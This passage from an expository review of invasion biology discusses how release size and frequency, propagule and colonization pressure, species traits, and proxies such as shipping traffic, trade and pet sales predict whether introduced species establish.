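At the last count, about 36% of the populations from a single release were alive, compared with 31% of those from two releases and almost none of those from four. No batch in the four-release tanks contained more than six mysids. Sinclair suspects that each batch dwindled before the next one arrived, perhaps because there were too few mysids to swarm. But the experiment could not distinguish an Allee effect from chance deaths or a loss of genetic variation.

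The survival rates are weaker evidence about establishment than they appear. The number of mysids fell over time on all three schedules, and even 24 may have been far below the critical size, since natural swarms can contain tens of thousands. The experiment mostly shows that larger groups take longer to disappear.

Sinclair and Arnott found the opposite pattern in *Skistodiaptomus oregonensis*, a copepod (another small crustacean) that also needs a mate. A single release of two copepods died out in 83% of tanks, and a single release of eight died out in 75%. Four weekly releases of two, also eight in total, died out in only 33%. Each schedule had 12 tanks, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between schedules was statistically significant.

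The experiment cannot establish why the single releases did so badly. They all took place on the same day, so a poor batch of animals or bad weather could have affected every one of them, while the repeated releases took place on four dates. Spreading this risk is an advantage of dividing a release, but the experiment cannot show how large that advantage usually is because it tried only one date for the single releases.

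In the same study, the water flea *Daphnia pulicaria* survived in 35 of 36 tanks, regardless of the release schedule. It reproduces asexually in summer, and two founders were usually enough. Since almost every population succeeded, dividing the founders among several releases could hardly have made a difference.

Drake, Baggenstos and Lodge (2005) ran an earlier experiment with a related species, *Daphnia magna*. Koontz and colleagues report that in this experiment more frequent introductions increased population growth, but only the total number of founders affected the chance of establishment. However, Drake's team stopped adding animals once a population had died out. This ruled out rescue, one of the main benefits of repeated releases, and meant that populations that failed early received fewer founders in total.

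Crowding may be the main problem for oysters. Hedge, O'Connor and Johnston (2012), in *Manipulating the intrinsic parameters of propagule pressure*, released larvae of the invasive Pacific oyster in the field and varied the size and frequency of the releases while keeping the total constant. Frequent small releases produced populations more than 65% larger than infrequent large ones did. The share of larvae that settled was also more than 85% greater in smaller, less dense releases. Predators reduced survival but did not change the pattern. These results concern settlement and early numbers, and populations of either size might have lasted.

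### When each pattern wins

Many small releases work better when a large release would be overcrowded, or when a small group can grow without help and the main danger is something that strikes a whole release at once. A few large releases work better when small groups tend to shrink. Similarly, Simberloff writes in his review that larger releases mainly reduce the danger from demographic stochasticity, and more numerous releases mainly that from environmental stochasticity.

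If both dangers are serious, each release should be safely above the critical size, and any founders left over should go into further releases at other sites or times. If there are too few founders for even one such group, and they can't all be released together, the small groups should follow each other quickly at the same site.

This rule is hard to apply because the critical size is rarely known. How a species reproduces does not reliably predict it, since the mysids and the copepods both need mates but gave opposite results. Dividing founders into very small groups is risky without an estimate of the critical size.

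To prevent invasions, Sinclair recommends limiting the size of each release where Allee effects are likely, partly because size is easier to regulate than frequency. Such a limit may fail if small releases become frequent enough to add up. Wittmann and colleagues found that the product of size and frequency often predicted success better than either did alone, even in many cases where large releases had the advantage. A rule that halves the size of each release but allows twice as many leaves that product unchanged.

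Further releases can also help a species that has already established. Simberloff notes that a continuing supply of founders, especially from several sources, can restore the genetic variation that a small founding group lacks. Koontz and colleagues recommend preventing new introductions to a site even when the species is already there.

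## Why numbers predict better than species traits

Most of the experiments described so far tested one species at a time and varied the number of individuals released. Historical records are harder to interpret because the species that people released in large numbers also differed from the others in size, diet and breeding habits. A trait can therefore seem to help species establish when the species that have it succeeded because they had more founders.

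### Numbers as a null model

Suppose every founder of every species has a 2% chance of leaving a surviving line. Dealers release small birds, which are easy to ship, 100 at a time, but large birds only ten at a time. By the formula for independent founders, the small species establish 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100) and the large ones 18% of the time (1 − 0.98^10). A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that small bodies help birds to establish, although body size has no effect here. The difference would vanish if the researcher compared releases with equal numbers of birds.

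Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac (2006) argued in *Propagule pressure: a null model for biological invasions* that researchers should rule out differences in the number of individuals released before crediting a trait for a species' establishment. A null model describes the pattern expected if the factor under study has no effect. Here it predicts that species with and without the trait establish equally often when people release them in equal numbers. Colautti and colleagues use the term "propagule bias" for an uneven supply of founders that produces false patterns.

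Propagule bias can also reverse a real effect. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance of establishing a population if it is a large bird and 1% if it is a small one. With the same release sizes as before, the small species still establish 63% of the time and the large ones 18%. With 50 founders of each, the large species would establish 64% of the time and the small ones 39%.

Colautti and colleagues give an example from the Great Lakes region, where flowering rush, a water plant, grows in two forms. The more widespread form has larger flowers, which might attract more pollinators, but it produces very few viable seeds compared with the other form. Its wider spread is more likely due to people introducing it more often.

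Colautti and colleagues scanned about 1,000 abstracts and found 79 studies that compared the traits of successful invaders with those of other species. Only 13 of the 79 explicitly considered propagule pressure. Across these and a larger set of studies of invaded habitats, propagule pressure was positively associated with success in 55 of 64 comparisons and negatively associated in none. Only three of 13 species traits showed a consistent pattern. Successful invaders tended to germinate well, produce many offspring and use habitats similar to those of the species they were compared with.

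That contrast is somewhat unfair to traits. Four of the 13 had too few studies to test, so the count should be three out of nine. One of the untested four, a history of invading elsewhere, had been positive in all six studies that examined it. The review also counted only results that appeared in abstracts, where researchers tend to report what worked, and it recorded the direction of each result but not its size.

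Release records are so scarce that most researchers who study species traits have little choice but to ignore the number of founders. Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues (2004), in *Global patterns of introduction effort and establishment success in birds*, warned that such studies will be flawed if that number varies with the traits.

### Why traits predict less

In the curve 1 − exp(−*aN*), *N* is the number of founders and *a* reflects each founder's chance of establishing a population, which the species' traits affect. Doubling *a* has exactly the same effect as doubling *N*. Numbers predict better because a count of founders measures *N* directly, whereas traits such as body size or diet are only a rough guide to *a*.

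Traits also cannot explain why one release of a species fails and another succeeds, because a trait such as typical clutch size is the same in every release. If a species establishes in six places out of ten, a researcher who knows everything about its biology but nothing about the releases can do no better than predict success every time and be wrong four times. The number of founders can differ between releases, as can the weather and the site.

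Transport also makes the effects of species traits harder to detect, because it selects which species arrive. If only hardy animals survive a long voyage, every released species will be hardy, and hardiness will seem to make no difference to establishment even if it is essential. Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues therefore studied transport, release and establishment separately in parrots (*Influences on the transport and establishment of exotic bird species*), since different factors probably act at each step.

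Depending on which species they compare, researchers can mistake traits that got a species transported and released for traits that helped it establish. They have compared established invaders with native species, with species that stayed in the invaders' home region, and with introduced species that failed to establish. Only the failed species went through the same transport and release as the invaders. Colautti and colleagues point out that species carried to the Great Lakes in ballast water may share traits that helped them enter and survive the tanks but did not necessarily help them in the lakes.

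Finally, the value of a trait depends on the place. A thick coat helps in a cold climate but may be a burden in a hot one, so its average effect across many introductions can be close to zero even if it matters in each. Results for body size were mixed in the 2006 review. Eight studies found that successful invaders were larger than the comparison species, six found that they were smaller, and three found no difference. Extra founders, by contrast, help almost everywhere a species can live and rarely do harm except through crowding.

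### Traits that still matter once founders are counted

Species traits sometimes matter, and the null model would be too strong if it implied otherwise. Daniel Sol, Miquel Vall-llosera and colleagues tested several traits in a 2012 study of birds. An earlier version of the study, in Vall-llosera's thesis, *Avian invasions: from basic to applied research*, covers 2,760 introductions of 428 species. The number of founders is known for 832 of those introductions, and Moulton and Cropper later re-analysed these.

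The team first tested the old idea that fast-breeding species should be good invaders because they spend less time at dangerously low numbers. They estimated each species' maximum growth rate from its fecundity, age at first breeding and lifespan. This rate did not predict establishment, whether or not the analysis included the number of founders. Species with larger clutches did worse. That pattern remained when the team accounted for founder numbers but faded when they added brain size, so brain size was the more likely confounder.

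Simulations suggest why growth rate has so little apparent effect in the historical records. Faster growth protected populations mainly when there were very few founders, and many recorded releases were much larger. In the bird data, the estimated benefit of fast growth increased as the analysis narrowed to smaller releases, but it was never statistically significant.

The number of breeding attempts a bird can expect over its life did predict success. This was measured as "brood value", which is lower for birds that can expect more attempts. Birds with many attempts can lose one brood, or skip a season, with little effect on their lifetime reproduction while they learn about an unfamiliar place. In the best model, which covered 635 introductions, doubling the number of lifetime attempts multiplied the odds of establishment by about 1.9, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.9. Birds that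 used more types of habitat or had large brains for their size also did better. The model included the number of founders, so larger releases alone do not explain these species' success.

The effect of body size is less clear. Blackburn, Cassey and Lockwood (2009), in *The role of species traits in the establishment success of exotic birds*, pooled earlier studies and found that heavier species were generally more likely to establish, while the thesis found no general effect. Neither the pooled studies nor the later work showed a consistent advantage for large clutches.

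Vall-llosera's model also estimated how much species still differed in their odds of establishing after accounting for founder numbers, brood value, brain size and habitat use. A species one standard deviation above average in this remaining variation had 3.8 times the odds of an average species. The equivalent figure for countries was 5.6. Species therefore differ a great deal in their ability to establish, and the results for individual traits are weak partly because researchers know little about which traits to measure.

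### Simulating traits and numbers together

A simulation avoids gaps in the records because researchers know every plant's traits and every arrival. Vedder, Leidinger and Cabral (2021), in *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, simulated plants on a small island of 25 one-hectare squares. They let a native community develop for 500 years, then spent another 1,000 simulated years introducing plants from a pool of 100 foreign species. Either one or ten plants arrived each year, always in the same square. The team also varied temperature and the share of plants killed by disturbance, and ran each of the eight combinations 60 times.

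Across all 480 runs, only 28 species became invasive, which the team defined as founding a population outside the entry square. Roughly 22 did so with ten arrivals a year and six with one, an almost fourfold difference. With so few successes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10. High temperature, which speeds up growth and reproduction in the model, made a two- to threefold difference, and disturbance had only a slight effect.

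The number of foreign species introduced was almost the same at both rates, so the extra successes came mainly from introducing more individuals. The model's rules explain part of this effect, because plants could not pollinate themselves and could mate only within their own square. At one arrival a year, a plant might wait decades for a mate of its own species. Raising the rate to 100 arrivals a year did not increase invasions further, perhaps because earlier arrivals had filled the island's niches.

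Traits also mattered. The invasive species were better adapted to local conditions than the natives on average, and their seeds travelled further. They tolerated a wider range of rainfall but a narrower range of temperature. Vedder and colleagues suggest that close adaptation to temperature helped them compete where they landed, and that broad tolerance of rainfall let them spread across the lowlands. A general measure of "tolerance" would have mixed these opposite patterns. Long-distance seeds were an advantage partly because a species had to leave its first square to count as successful.

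Vedder and colleagues identify propagule pressure and this combination of traits as the most influential factors. They did not measure the two on a common scale, so their simulation does not show which has more influence.

### What numbers may stand in for

The null model's logic also applies in reverse, since the number of founders may be a proxy for hardiness, abundance or fast breeding.

Suppose a dealer ships 100 birds of each of two species. Eighty of the hardy species and ten of the frail species survive the voyage. After release, each hardy bird has a 4% chance of leaving a surviving line, and each frail bird has a 1% chance. The hardy species then establishes 96% of the time and the frail species 10%. If the species differed only in the number released, with a 1% chance per bird for both, the figures would be 55% and 10%, so nearly half of the apparent effect of numbers is due to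 hardiness.

Abundance could be misleading in the same way. Common species are easy to catch in large numbers, and they may be common because they cope with many conditions. People may also release more animals of species they expect to succeed, although they are sometimes wrong, as with the game birds. In the 832 bird introductions, however, confounding had mostly hidden the effect of founder numbers, which looked larger once Blackburn's group allowed for the kind of bird and the location.

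Colautti and colleagues offer two replies to the worry that species likelier to succeed are also introduced in larger numbers. One is that the link between numbers and establishment also appears in accidental introductions, where nobody chooses the species. For example, nature reserves with more visitors have more introduced plants, and countries that import more goods have more established foreign species. This answers the concern that people release more of the species they expect to succeed, but hardy and common species are also more likely to end up in cargo. Visitors and trade may also bring more species and disturb more land, and either could raise the number of invaders even if the number of founders per species stayed the same.

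Their other, stronger reply is that larger releases also establish more often in biological control experiments on a single species. These experiments show that the number of individuals released has its own effect on establishment, but not how much of the association in any particular set of historical records is due to that effect.

### The number of species released

Numbers also confound comparisons between places, because the number of established species in a place depends on its colonization pressure, the number of species introduced there. *Colonization pressure* (Blackburn, Cassey and Duncan, 2020) therefore proposed this number as a second null model for invasion biology.

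Colonization pressure and propagule pressure have different limits. Suppose people introduce 100 species, each with a 50% chance of establishing, so about 50 succeed. Doubling the number of species raises the expected total to 100. If founders are independent, doubling the founders of each species instead raises each one's chance to 75% and the expected total to 75. Adding more founders can never raise the total above the 100 species introduced. Duncan and colleagues found the same difference in their model of species richness.

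Blackburn and colleagues examined how many foreign bird species had become established on 35 islands and archipelagos. When they left out the number of species introduced, the size of the human population and the island's isolation explained 65% of the variation. Adding the number introduced, along with island area, raised this to 93% and greatly reduced the estimated effects of population and isolation. The number introduced explained 89% by itself. A researcher who didn't know that number might have concluded that isolated islands are easy to invade, when much of the pattern came from how many species people took there.

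Some of the 89% arises simply because the number of species introduced is the sum of those that established and those that failed. If successes and failures varied independently and by equal amounts, the total would still explain about half the variation in successes. Successes and failures were about equally common on islands, so roughly 50% is a fairer baseline than zero, and the observed 89% is well above it.

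Dyer, Cassey and colleagues (2017) found a similar result worldwide in *The Global Distribution and Drivers of Alien Bird Species Richness*, where the number of species introduced was the strongest predictor of how many foreign bird species an area has. They note that this was not inevitable, because failed introductions and later spread could have erased the original pattern of releases.

Trait patterns among introduced species also depend on which species people choose to release in each place. Introduced birds tend to be larger at higher latitudes, as native birds are. Blackburn and colleagues report that this is mainly because people released larger birds there, rather than because of the cold climate. Differences in survival altered the pattern somewhat but did not create it.

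When people introduce many species, they may release only a few individuals of each. People brought about 120 bird species to New Zealand, but so many birds died at sea that most species had very few founders. More than 80 of the species failed to establish.

### What "strongest predictor" can mean

The ranking depends partly on how researchers group the predictors. In the global analysis of 4,346 introductions of 708 bird species, Redding and colleagues (2019) found that location variables mattered most as a group. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* reports that propagule pressure ranked first among single variables.

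"Strongest" can also mean most clearly detected. In Vall-llosera's best model, the estimate for founder numbers was 7.3 times its standard error, compared with 3.8 times for habitat use and about 2.7 times for brood value. A higher ratio is stronger evidence that an effect exists, but it doesn't mean the effect is larger.

Doubling a species trait may change the odds of establishment more than doubling the number of founders. Doubling a bird's lifetime breeding attempts multiplied its odds by about 1.9, while the slope of 0.96 from the 832 introductions implies that doubling the founders multiplied the odds by only 1.3. The two figures come from different models, and the first is uncertain. But the number of founders ranged from two to over four million, or about 21 doublings, whereas most species in the thesis fell within about four doublings of breeding attempts. The number of founders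 can therefore explain more of the variation in the records even if each doubling has a smaller effect.

The number of individuals introduced may be the most useful predictor for someone trying to prevent invasions, because people can change it. Although a port authority cannot alter a species trait such as brain size, it may be able to reduce how many stowaways arrive.

An official deciding whether to allow imports of a new species can look up its diet, climate and breeding habits, but can't yet know how many individuals will escape, which depends partly on the decision. Colautti and colleagues warn that classifying a species as harmless could increase imports and so help it to establish. A risk assessment based only on traits would miss this effect, and one based on numbers would need a forecast of how many individuals will arrive.

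## Estimating arrivals from traffic, trade and sales

Forecasting how many individuals will arrive is difficult because hardly anyone counts current arrivals. Ports record ship visits but not the larvae in ballast tanks, and pet shops record sales but not the turtles that customers later release into ponds. Researchers therefore use measurable proxies, such as ship visits or sales, in place of the unknown number of releases.

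### From journeys to live arrivals

For accidental introductions, the usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

live arrivals = journeys × share contaminated × organisms per contaminated journey × share surviving

Suppose 1,000 containers reach a port each year, 5% of them hold a certain insect, each of those holds 20 insects, and 10% of the insects survive the trip. The port then receives 100 live insects a year.

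The errors in this calculation multiply. Suppose the number of containers is exact but each of the other three figures could be wrong by a factor of two. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the true number of insects could be as low as 12 or as high as 800. Independent errors partly cancel, and combining them in the standard way gives a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3), or a range of 30 to 330.

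The total also doesn't show how the insects are grouped. In the example, 50 containers hold insects. If 10% survive, there could be two survivors in each container, or the cold could have killed every insect in 45 containers and none in the other five, leaving five groups of 20. If the species has an Allee effect, those five groups are much more likely to establish a population than 50 pairs.

A proxy such as ship traffic can still be useful when nobody knows how many organisms each ship carries. If every ship carries the same number of larvae, a port with twice as many ships receives twice as many larvae. On a logarithmic scale, the unknown number per ship shifts the whole establishment curve sideways without changing its slope. This may help explain why Cassey and colleagues found no detectable difference between effects measured with proxies and with counts. However, if the number per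 ship varies unpredictably between ports, the proxy adds noise, which usually flattens the curve. Setting a limit on the number of organisms released still requires knowing how many each ship carries.

Proxies are better for ranking sources than for counting arrivals. *Modelling the Arrival of Invasive Organisms via the International Marine Shipping Network* simulated how the khapra beetle, a pest of stored grain, might spread between ports. The researchers did not know how readily the beetle does so, but the results stayed stable despite this uncertainty, so officials could still use them to decide which sources to check first.

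### Seeds carried to Antarctica

Antarctica has so few visitors that researchers can measure part of the chain directly. In the summer of 2007–08, a team led by Steven Chown surveyed nearly 5,700 travellers and vacuumed the clothes and bags of about 850, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antarctic plants under siege from invasive species, report finds*. These 850 were roughly 2% of that season's visitors. The team found 2,686 seeds, and Popular Science's *Stowaway Seeds Carried By Unwitting Humans Are Colonizing Antarctica* (2012) reports that about one in five visitors carried seeds.

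The average person in the sample carried about three seeds. Multiplying that by 40,000 visitors would give about 126,000 seeds, but the team estimated only about 70,000, probably because scientists made up a larger share of the sample than of all visitors. Yong (2012), in *Scientists and tourists bring thousands of alien seeds into Antarctica*, reports that about 33,000 tourists brought about 32,000 seeds, or roughly one each, while about 7,000 scientists brought about 39,000, or between five and six each. Chown explained that scientists tend to reuse their gear and visit many natural sites, whereas tourists often receive new outer clothing for the trip. Using visitor numbers as the proxy would have made tourists appear to be nearly five times as large a source of seeds as scientists, although they brought fewer.

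Chown's team also mapped where the seeds were most likely to establish, based on where they entered and the local climate. The western Antarctic Peninsula had the highest risk. At least half of the seeds came from cold environments, so some could plausibly survive there. Annual bluegrass had already spread to several stations on the peninsula, which fits the map, but a good test would need invasions that happened after the team drew it.

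The weakest part of the estimate is the step from carrying a seed to dropping it. Vacuuming collected all the seeds people had brought with them, but a seed stuck in the lining of a camera bag may well leave with its owner.

Seeds also arrive with cargo and vehicles. *Invasive non-native species likely to threaten biodiversity and ecosystems* (2020) reports that cargo and building materials for a single research station, Halley VI, brought in an estimated 5,000 seeds, about as many as 900 scientists would carry. In another incident, four construction vehicles carried more than 132 kg of soil containing living plants, insects and microbes. For invertebrates, clothing seems to be a minor route. Staff at Scott Base intercepted 68 species over 11 years. Food accounted for 60% of the interceptions and clothing and equipment for 11%, according to *Biological invasions*, a global review from 2025.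 The number of visitors is therefore probably a better proxy for seeds than for insects.

### Ships as carriers

Researchers cannot search every cargo ship, so models of marine invasions start from traffic records. One such model, which Seebens published with Gastner and Blasius in 2013, used almost three million movements by 32,000 ships between 1,469 ports in 2007 and 2008. Seebens describes these data in *The globalisation of marine coastal ecoregions caused by global shipping*.

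The model multiplies three probabilities for each voyage: that a species from the first port is not native to the second, that the ship introduces it alive, and that it establishes. Sardain, Sardain and Leung (2019), in *Global forecasts of shipping traffic and biological invasions to 2050*, give the equations:

P(alien) = (1 + γ/d)^(−β)

P(introduction) = (1 − e^(−λB)) × e^(−μt)

P(establishment) = α × exp{−½[(ΔT/σ_T)² + (ΔS/σ_S)²]}

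Here d is the distance between the ports, B is the volume of ballast water the ship discharges, t is the length of the voyage in days, and ΔT and ΔS are the differences in temperature and salinity. The other symbols are estimated constants.

With the constants that Sardain and colleagues used, a species from a port 1,000 km away has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being alien, because neighbouring ports share most of their species. At 10,000 km the chance is 24%. But longer voyages also lower the risk, because 2.3% of the organisms die each day and only half survive for 30 days. These two effects help to explain why the 2013 model put the highest risk at intermediate distances. Ricciardi (2016), in a commentary on later work, reports a different pattern, in which a species early in its invasion history colonized suitable habitats at any distance and only later spread to neighbouring regions.

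An error in the daily death rate matters more on longer trips. If the true rate were twice the assumed rate, the model would overestimate survival twofold after 30 days and fourfold after 60. Mortality in the model also depends only on time, whereas Tzeng, Floerl and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the probability of a successful marine bioinvasion*, treat the range of conditions along the route as a separate risk factor.

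Even if the two ports have identical water, the model gives an alien species that arrives alive only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of establishing. For a 30-day voyage of 10,000 km, the three probabilities multiply to about 1.1 in 100,000. The model assumes that each voyage succeeds or fails independently, as the simplest establishment curve does for founders. A thousand such voyages have about a 1% chance of causing an invasion, 10,000 have an 11% chance, and 100,000 have a 67% chance. Because it assumes independence, the model leaves out Allee effects and the possibility that several small arrivals add up.

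The amount of ballast water hardly matters in Sardain and colleagues' version. Their value for λ is 45.74 per cubic metre, so if the published units are correct, discharging a tenth of a cubic metre brings the first part of P(introduction) to 99%. Real discharges are far larger, so the model in effect counts voyages.

### Forecasts to 2050

Sardain and colleagues wanted to know how invasions would change as trade grows. They fitted a gravity model to records of more than 50 million voyages between 2006 and 2014. In this model, traffic between two regions increases with the size of their economies and decreases with the distance between them. The model also included population, shared languages and trade agreements.

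They fitted the model to traffic from 2006 to 2009, then tested it by predicting traffic in 2014, which they had not used in the fitting. The model explained 90% of the variation between routes. It predicted that traffic would grow 1.81-fold, and the actual growth was 2.03-fold.

They then forecast that ships would make 3.4 to 13 times as many voyages between regions in 2050 as in 2014. The range is wide because it covers five scenarios for the world economy as well as statistical uncertainty. Growth was highest in two scenarios, one based on sustainable development and one on fossil fuels, because both involve rising incomes and less inequality between countries.

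The average number of expected invasions per region is projected to rise from 1.18 a year in 2014 to between 3.9 and 23.4 in 2050. With traffic held at its 2014 level, changes in water temperature and salinity lower the average slightly, to 1.14. Almost all of the predicted increase therefore comes from growth in shipping traffic.

The invasion forecast is much less well tested than the traffic forecast. Sardain and colleagues adjusted their invasion model to reproduce the probabilities published from the 2013 model, and did not check it against new invasions. The 90% figure applies only to their predictions of ship traffic. They also assumed that the risk per voyage stays the same, although new rules on ballast water could lower it. They present the results mainly as a comparison of regions and scenarios rather than a precise count of future invasions.

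The traffic data may also exaggerate past growth. They show traffic between regions rising 3.6-fold in the eight years to 2014, while satellite measurements that Sardain and colleagues cite show a fourfold rise over the 20 years to 2012. The two sources measure different things, but part of the faster growth in the traffic data may come from more ships carrying tracking equipment. If so, the forecast could be too high.

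Voyage counts can fall while risk rises. When the Covid-19 pandemic and the blockage of the Suez Canal disrupted trade, many ships sat still for long periods. *Global marine biosecurity and ship lay-ups* (2022) warns that organisms build up quickly on the hulls of stationary ships and can stay there for months or years. A model that used voyages as a proxy for arrivals would have given a lower estimate while the number of organisms per ship was rising.

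### The comb jelly and the busiest port

Seebens, Briski and colleagues (2019), in *Non-native species spread in a complex network*, simulated the spread of one species through the shipping network instead of adding up independent voyages. They chose *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, a comb jelly from the Atlantic coast of the Americas that invaded the Black Sea in the early 1980s and later reached the Mediterranean, Baltic and North Seas. Each of 1,477 ports and 33,566 ships had its own simulated population. Populations in ports could grow only above a critical density, which was higher where the water suited the species less, while populations in ballast tanks steadily died off.

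The researchers ran the model from four parts of the US coast. They assumed that frequent arrivals cause early invasions and keep populations genetically similar, so they then compared the time the jelly took to invade each European site with the genetic differences between the American and European populations. The best model explained 65% of the variation in the genetic differences.

During the two years of data, 2,437 ships left Chesapeake Bay, more than nine times as many as left Narragansett Bay. At the start of the simulation, Europe received 100 to 1,000 times as many comb jellies from Chesapeake Bay as from the other areas. But jellies from Chesapeake Bay never established in Europe in the best model, and they established there in only 2% of the 197 models that fitted almost as well. Jellies from Narragansett Bay invaded the Baltic in 94% of those 197 models.

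According to Seebens and colleagues, ships from Chesapeake Bay mostly released jellies in ports that suited them poorly, and these jellies also failed to establish in other places along the way. Jellies from Tampa Bay founded three new populations in the United States before reaching the Mediterranean, and more ships then carried jellies from each new population. Arrivals in Europe from Tampa Bay therefore kept rising, while those from Chesapeake Bay stayed below 100 a day. Traffic from the native range was a poor proxy for arrivals because it left out the new populations.

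The model did not reproduce the invasion of the Black Sea, where the species was first found in Europe. One possible reason is that it used ship movements from 2007 and 2008 to simulate an invasion that began more than 20 years earlier. Seebens and colleagues also lacked data on traffic through Europe's inland canals and left out water currents.

Seebens and colleagues report a 50% probability of invasion when ships release 27 jellies a day, or 17 a day in the most suitable ports. This probability is the share of the well-fitting models in which a port was invaded, so it reflects uncertainty about the model's settings rather than the chance that a real release would succeed. The number of jellies also depends on guesses about quantities such as the volume of a port, and the researchers advise against taking it literally.

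### Boats moving between lakes

Recreational boats carry species between lakes in much the same way, but their trips are short and their owners choose where to go. *Optimal spatial-dynamic management to minimize the damages caused by aquatic invasive species* (Zipp, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines propagule pressure as the expected number of contaminated trips to a lake in a season. For each boater and day, it multiplies three probabilities: that the boater was at an infested lake the day before, that the boat left with a live organism, and that the boater visits the new lake that day.

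Suppose 200 boaters visit an infested lake on a Saturday, 5% of the boats leave with live organisms, and 10% of the boaters go to one clean lake on Sunday. The clean lake then receives an average of one contaminated boat per weekend. The calculation ignores boaters who wait until Monday, because Zipp and colleagues assume that most of the organisms survive for only about a day out of the water. It would therefore miss the few that survive longer in a damp boat.

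Their model also accounts for how boaters respond to the invasion. Boaters may go elsewhere if a lake is infested or charges a higher ramp fee, so past traffic can be a poor guide to future arrivals. Even if nobody changes their habits, the number of contaminated trips rises as more lakes become infested.

Zipp and colleagues designed the model to find the best fees and did not test its predictions against real invasions. Leung and colleagues' zebra mussel model is better supported because they tested it against later invasions, though that test could not show how many mussels each boat carried.

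### Sales of plants and pets

Estimating arrivals takes fewer steps when people buy the species on purpose, because nobody has to estimate how many containers or boats carry it by accident. The main unknown is how many of the organisms sold end up in the wild.

Sales are easier to interpret for garden plants because most buyers plant them outdoors, where seeds and fragments can escape, so a sale almost amounts to a release. The analysis of American ornamental plants described earlier used historic sales as its proxy for propagule pressure.

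Old nursery catalogues show which plants were on sale and for how long, but not how many were sold. A plant's years on the market also reflect more than the number sold. Suppose one species sells 100 plants a year for 50 years and another sells 500 a year for ten years. The totals are equal, but the first species has had more time to escape and has been exposed to a wider range of weather. Nurseries also have a reason to drop plants that keep dying in local gardens, so a long time on the market may partly be a sign of hardiness.

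Arrivals are harder to estimate for pets because most pets spend their lives in captivity. Even so, escaped or released pets have founded many populations. *Turning Negatives into Positives for Pet Trading and Keeping* reports that people had introduced at least 140 non-native reptiles and amphibians to Florida by 2010, almost 85% of them through the pet trade. American bullfrogs and slider turtles, the most commonly traded amphibians and reptiles in the United States, are also among the world's most invasive species. For aquatic animals, *Identifying potential emerging invasive non-native species* (Dickey 2023) cites Duggan and colleagues (2006), who studied aquarium fish, and Chucholl (2013) as linking a species' availability in the trade to more releases.

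*Quantifying global colonization pressures of alien vertebrates from wildlife trade* (2023) lists 7,780 species of land vertebrates traded alive worldwide. About 86% of them, or nearly 6,700 species, are sold outside their native range, and 12.2% of those, or a little over 800, have established somewhere. Countries where dealers sell more foreign species tend to have more established ones.

The 12.2% is not the success rate of releases, because many of the other species may never have escaped, though some may have failed in the wild. The database also counts species rather than individuals, so it measures colonization pressure, not how many animals of each species people released.

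General trade figures have a similar problem. *Drivers of alien species composition in bird markets across the world* cites several studies in which countries with more imports reported more invasive species. Capinha, Essl and colleagues (2023) found that countries with more trade also recorded alien species earlier. Both patterns would be expected if trade brings in more individuals, but rich trading countries may also have more biologists looking for new species. They would then report more species, and sooner, even if arrivals were the same.

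### Why popular species establish

Popular pets and garden plants may establish more often because people release more of them, because they have been on sale longer, or because the traits that make them popular also help them survive in the wild. These explanations are hard to separate because each can produce the same link between popularity and establishment.

Suppose owners release ten animals of a species each year for ten years, and each animal independently has a 0.2% chance of founding a population. The species then has an 18% chance of establishing. Changing only one of these conditions can raise that chance to 63%: owners could release 50 animals a year, continue releasing them for 50 years, or release animals that each have a 1% chance of founding a population. A researcher who knew only that the species had established could not tell which of these had happened.

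Better data can help separate the effects of release numbers, time and hardiness. If the number of releases matters, species that sell more should establish more often than species with similar traits that have been on sale for the same time. To find an effect of time, researchers would compare species with the same total sales but different dates of first sale. If hardiness matters, popular species should establish more often even when owners release the same number of animals over the same period.

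There is good evidence that people favour species whose traits make them good invaders. *Human activities favour prolific life histories in both traded and introduced vertebrates* found that mammals, reptiles and amphibians were more likely to be traded and introduced if they bred fast and had a long reproductive life. Earlier work by the same team found that species in these groups that produce many offspring were also more likely to establish and spread. Dealers have an obvious reason to prefer such animals, which are cheap to breed. Some of the apparent effect of sales on establishment may therefore be due to prolific breeding.

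Ants provide a cleaner test because people started trading them as pets only recently. In *The online pet trade disperses highly invasive ant species* (2019), Gippet, Keller and Bertelsmeier explain that invasive species could be common in trade because trade gave them the opportunity to invade, or because the same traits make a species both invasive and easy to sell. In *Invasiveness is linked to greater commercial success in the global pet trade* (2021), Gippet and Bertelsmeier compared traded and untraded species and found that invasive species were strongly over-represented among the mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish sold as pets. Invasive species were also over-represented among traded ants, even though the ant trade is too young to have caused any of those invasions.

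The result for ants rules out the pet trade as the cause of that pattern, so neither the number of pets released nor their time on the market can explain it. The result is weaker evidence that buyers prefer hardy species, because invasive ants live in many countries, often in large numbers, and sellers may stock them simply because they are easy to collect. The result also does not show that releases are unimportant for other pets. If dealers favour species that are already good invaders, each extra release is more dangerous than the release of a typical species.

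### Animals that the records miss

A popular pet species may not establish in the wild. The corn snake is the most common foreign snake in captivity in South Africa, and people have found it in the wild in some urban areas, but *Herping the African Continent* (2026) reports that it has not established. The review suggests that its bright colours attract pet breeders. If people catch escaped snakes and take them home, sales will overstate the number that remain in the wild.

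Import records can be just as misleading when a species breeds well in captivity. Almost all the axolotls in the pet trade descend from six animals that arrived in Paris in 1864, according to the same review, so a count of wild imports alone would make the supply look tiny. Import records can also overstate releases of a species that dies quickly in captivity, because owners may keep buying replacements without releasing any.

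Online advertisements could fill some of these gaps, since they show which species are for sale and sometimes where. *Pressure of Invasive Alien Species Trachemys scripta on Native Species* (2026) reports that online trade has helped spread invasive species, including the red-eared slider. The reptile trade involves thousands of species, but a relatively small number have historically dominated it, so a list of species on sale would be a poor guide to how many animals of each are sold. Sales within a country and unregulated sales are also much harder to track than legal imports.

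Counting advertisements gives only a rough estimate of how many turtles are sold, because one advertisement may offer a single turtle or a hundred hatchlings, and a seller may post the same animal on several sites. A second-hand sale adds no new animal to the country, but an owner trying to get rid of a full-grown turtle is probably more likely to release it than someone who has just bought a hatchling. Advertisements for unwanted pets might therefore track releases better than sales of new ones do.

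## Ballast water limits

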